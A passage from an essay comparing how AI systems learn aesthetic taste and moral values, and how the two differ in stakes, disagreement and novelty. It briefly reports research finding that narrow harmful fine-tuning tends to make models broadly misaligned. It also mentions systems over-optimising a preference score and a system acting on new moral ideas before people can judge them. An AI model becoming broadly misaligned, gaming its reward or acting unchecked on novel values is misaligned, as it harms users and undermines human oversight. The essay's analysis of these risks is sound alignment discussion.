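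These experiments are evidence that developers can't assume a language model's taste and morals will stay separate. None of them trained an image generator or a reward model, so they don't show that a taste for ugly pictures makes either one dangerous. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that models can learn a narrow harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned, but that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. If that also holds for taste, a model can learn unconventional taste without becoming broadly misaligned, but training won't produce that result by default. Developers who give an assistant unconventional taste should also test its answers to questions about money and medicine.

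### Where taste and morality differ

Taste and moral value pose many of the same problems for a learning system. People disagree about both and change their minds, their choices don't always reflect their values, and a score that predicts their choices can fail when a system over-optimises it. Taste and moral value also differ in ways that affect what a developer can safely do about these problems.

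Mistakes about taste usually do little harm. An illustrator can throw away 19 bad drafts to get one good one, while that kind of trial and error would be unacceptable in a hospital's rules for allocating organs. Helliwell points out that anyone who dislikes what an image generator does can stop using it, and she doesn't claim that aesthetic misalignment is as serious as the risks usually discussed in alignment. Because the stakes are low, taste is a good place to test methods such as asking users questions or learning from their edits. Mistakes matter more when millions of people use the same generator, because a slight bias towards one style could change what most new pictures look like without any single user noticing.

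Disagreements about taste are also easier to accommodate than disagreements about morality. Two people can hang different pictures on their own walls, so it is sensible to give each of them a separate reward model. Giving each user a separate moral code would be a bad solution, because a person who sees nothing wrong with fraud would get an assistant that helps with it. Taste becomes more like morality when people have to share the result, as when residents disagree about the design of a new town hall.

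The origin of a preference may also matter less in aesthetics than in ethics. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines how evolutionary explanations of people's values bear on alignment. If people hold a moral belief only because it helped their ancestors survive, that is a reason to doubt it. Someone who learns that their liking for open landscapes has the same origin can still enjoy them, though they might become less confident that such landscapes are more beautiful than others.

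Novelty is welcome in art, and morality sometimes needs it too. A system that perfectly matched common moral opinion when slavery was legal would have defended slavery. But people can look at a strange painting and judge it later, whereas a system that acts on a new moral idea may hurt someone before anyone can judge the idea. A system could reasonably produce strange paintings without asking anyone, while only proposing new moral ideas and letting people decide whether to act on them.

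These differences also limit what we can infer about learning moral values from success or failure with taste. A method that learns taste well did so where mistakes do little harm, so it may not be safe where they do serious harm. Even if a method learns taste badly, it could still do better with morality, because people agree far more about whether torture is wrong than about which abstract painting is best.
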